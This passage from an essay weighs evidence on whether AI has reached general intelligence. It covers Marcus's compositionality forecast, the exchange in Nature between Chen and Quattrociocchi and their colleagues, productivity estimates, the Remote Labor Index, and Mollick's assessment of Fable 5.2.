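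Marcus forecasts that clear failures of compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, a year from now. He made the forecast somewhat more precise by saying that he had found half a dozen in less than an hour and that even a teenager could see them. If a person can write and check one prompt a minute, six failures an hour is a failure rate of about 10%. A fair test would also need to limit prompt length, because people make mistakes too when a description is long enough.

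The evidence so far is mixed. The picture Willison posted in April of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican suggests that short prompts about who rides what no longer work well as tests. Harder prompts that the best generators fail are still easy to find, as GenOlympiad shows. Marcus will probably be right about image generators, but it is less clear that he will be right about text. Even if he is right about both, a system that fails on a tenth of the prompts a determined critic invents could still succeed on almost everything ordinary users request.

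### The exchange in Nature

In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in Nature that AI has already reached general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied there, and in a longer version on Marcus's newsletter, that much of the argument depends on benchmark results and on the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. They object that a far simpler chatbot, Eugene Goostman, reportedly passed a version of that test years ago by exploiting gullible judges.

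Their broader objection is that very different processes can produce similar behavior. In the 1960s psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then do the same with new ones, but hardly anyone believes they could reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a study in which language models and humans rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people became less sure while the models remained confident.

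Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that similar behavior alone gives no insight into whether a system has the abilities that make up general intelligence. The flexibility they want to see would itself have to show up in behavior. The news study revealed a difference in process because the researchers looked at harder cases, where the behavior also differed. More varied tests would likewise show the limits of a pigeon's skill. These examples are good reasons to distrust similar behavior on familiar cases, but not to dismiss behavioral evidence in general.

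They also point to economic evidence, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But this is a forecast, and companies can be slow to adopt a technology for many reasons besides its limitations. The Remote Labor Index is more direct evidence. When their reply appeared in February, the best score on the index was still in the low single digits, which strongly supported their position.

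Much of the disagreement is about how to define AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want to keep what they regard as its original meaning, which is robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and they accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening it. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick uses a definition between the two, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He thinks its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. A score of 41.3% against paid professionals fits that verdict fairly well, because "most" would require more than half.
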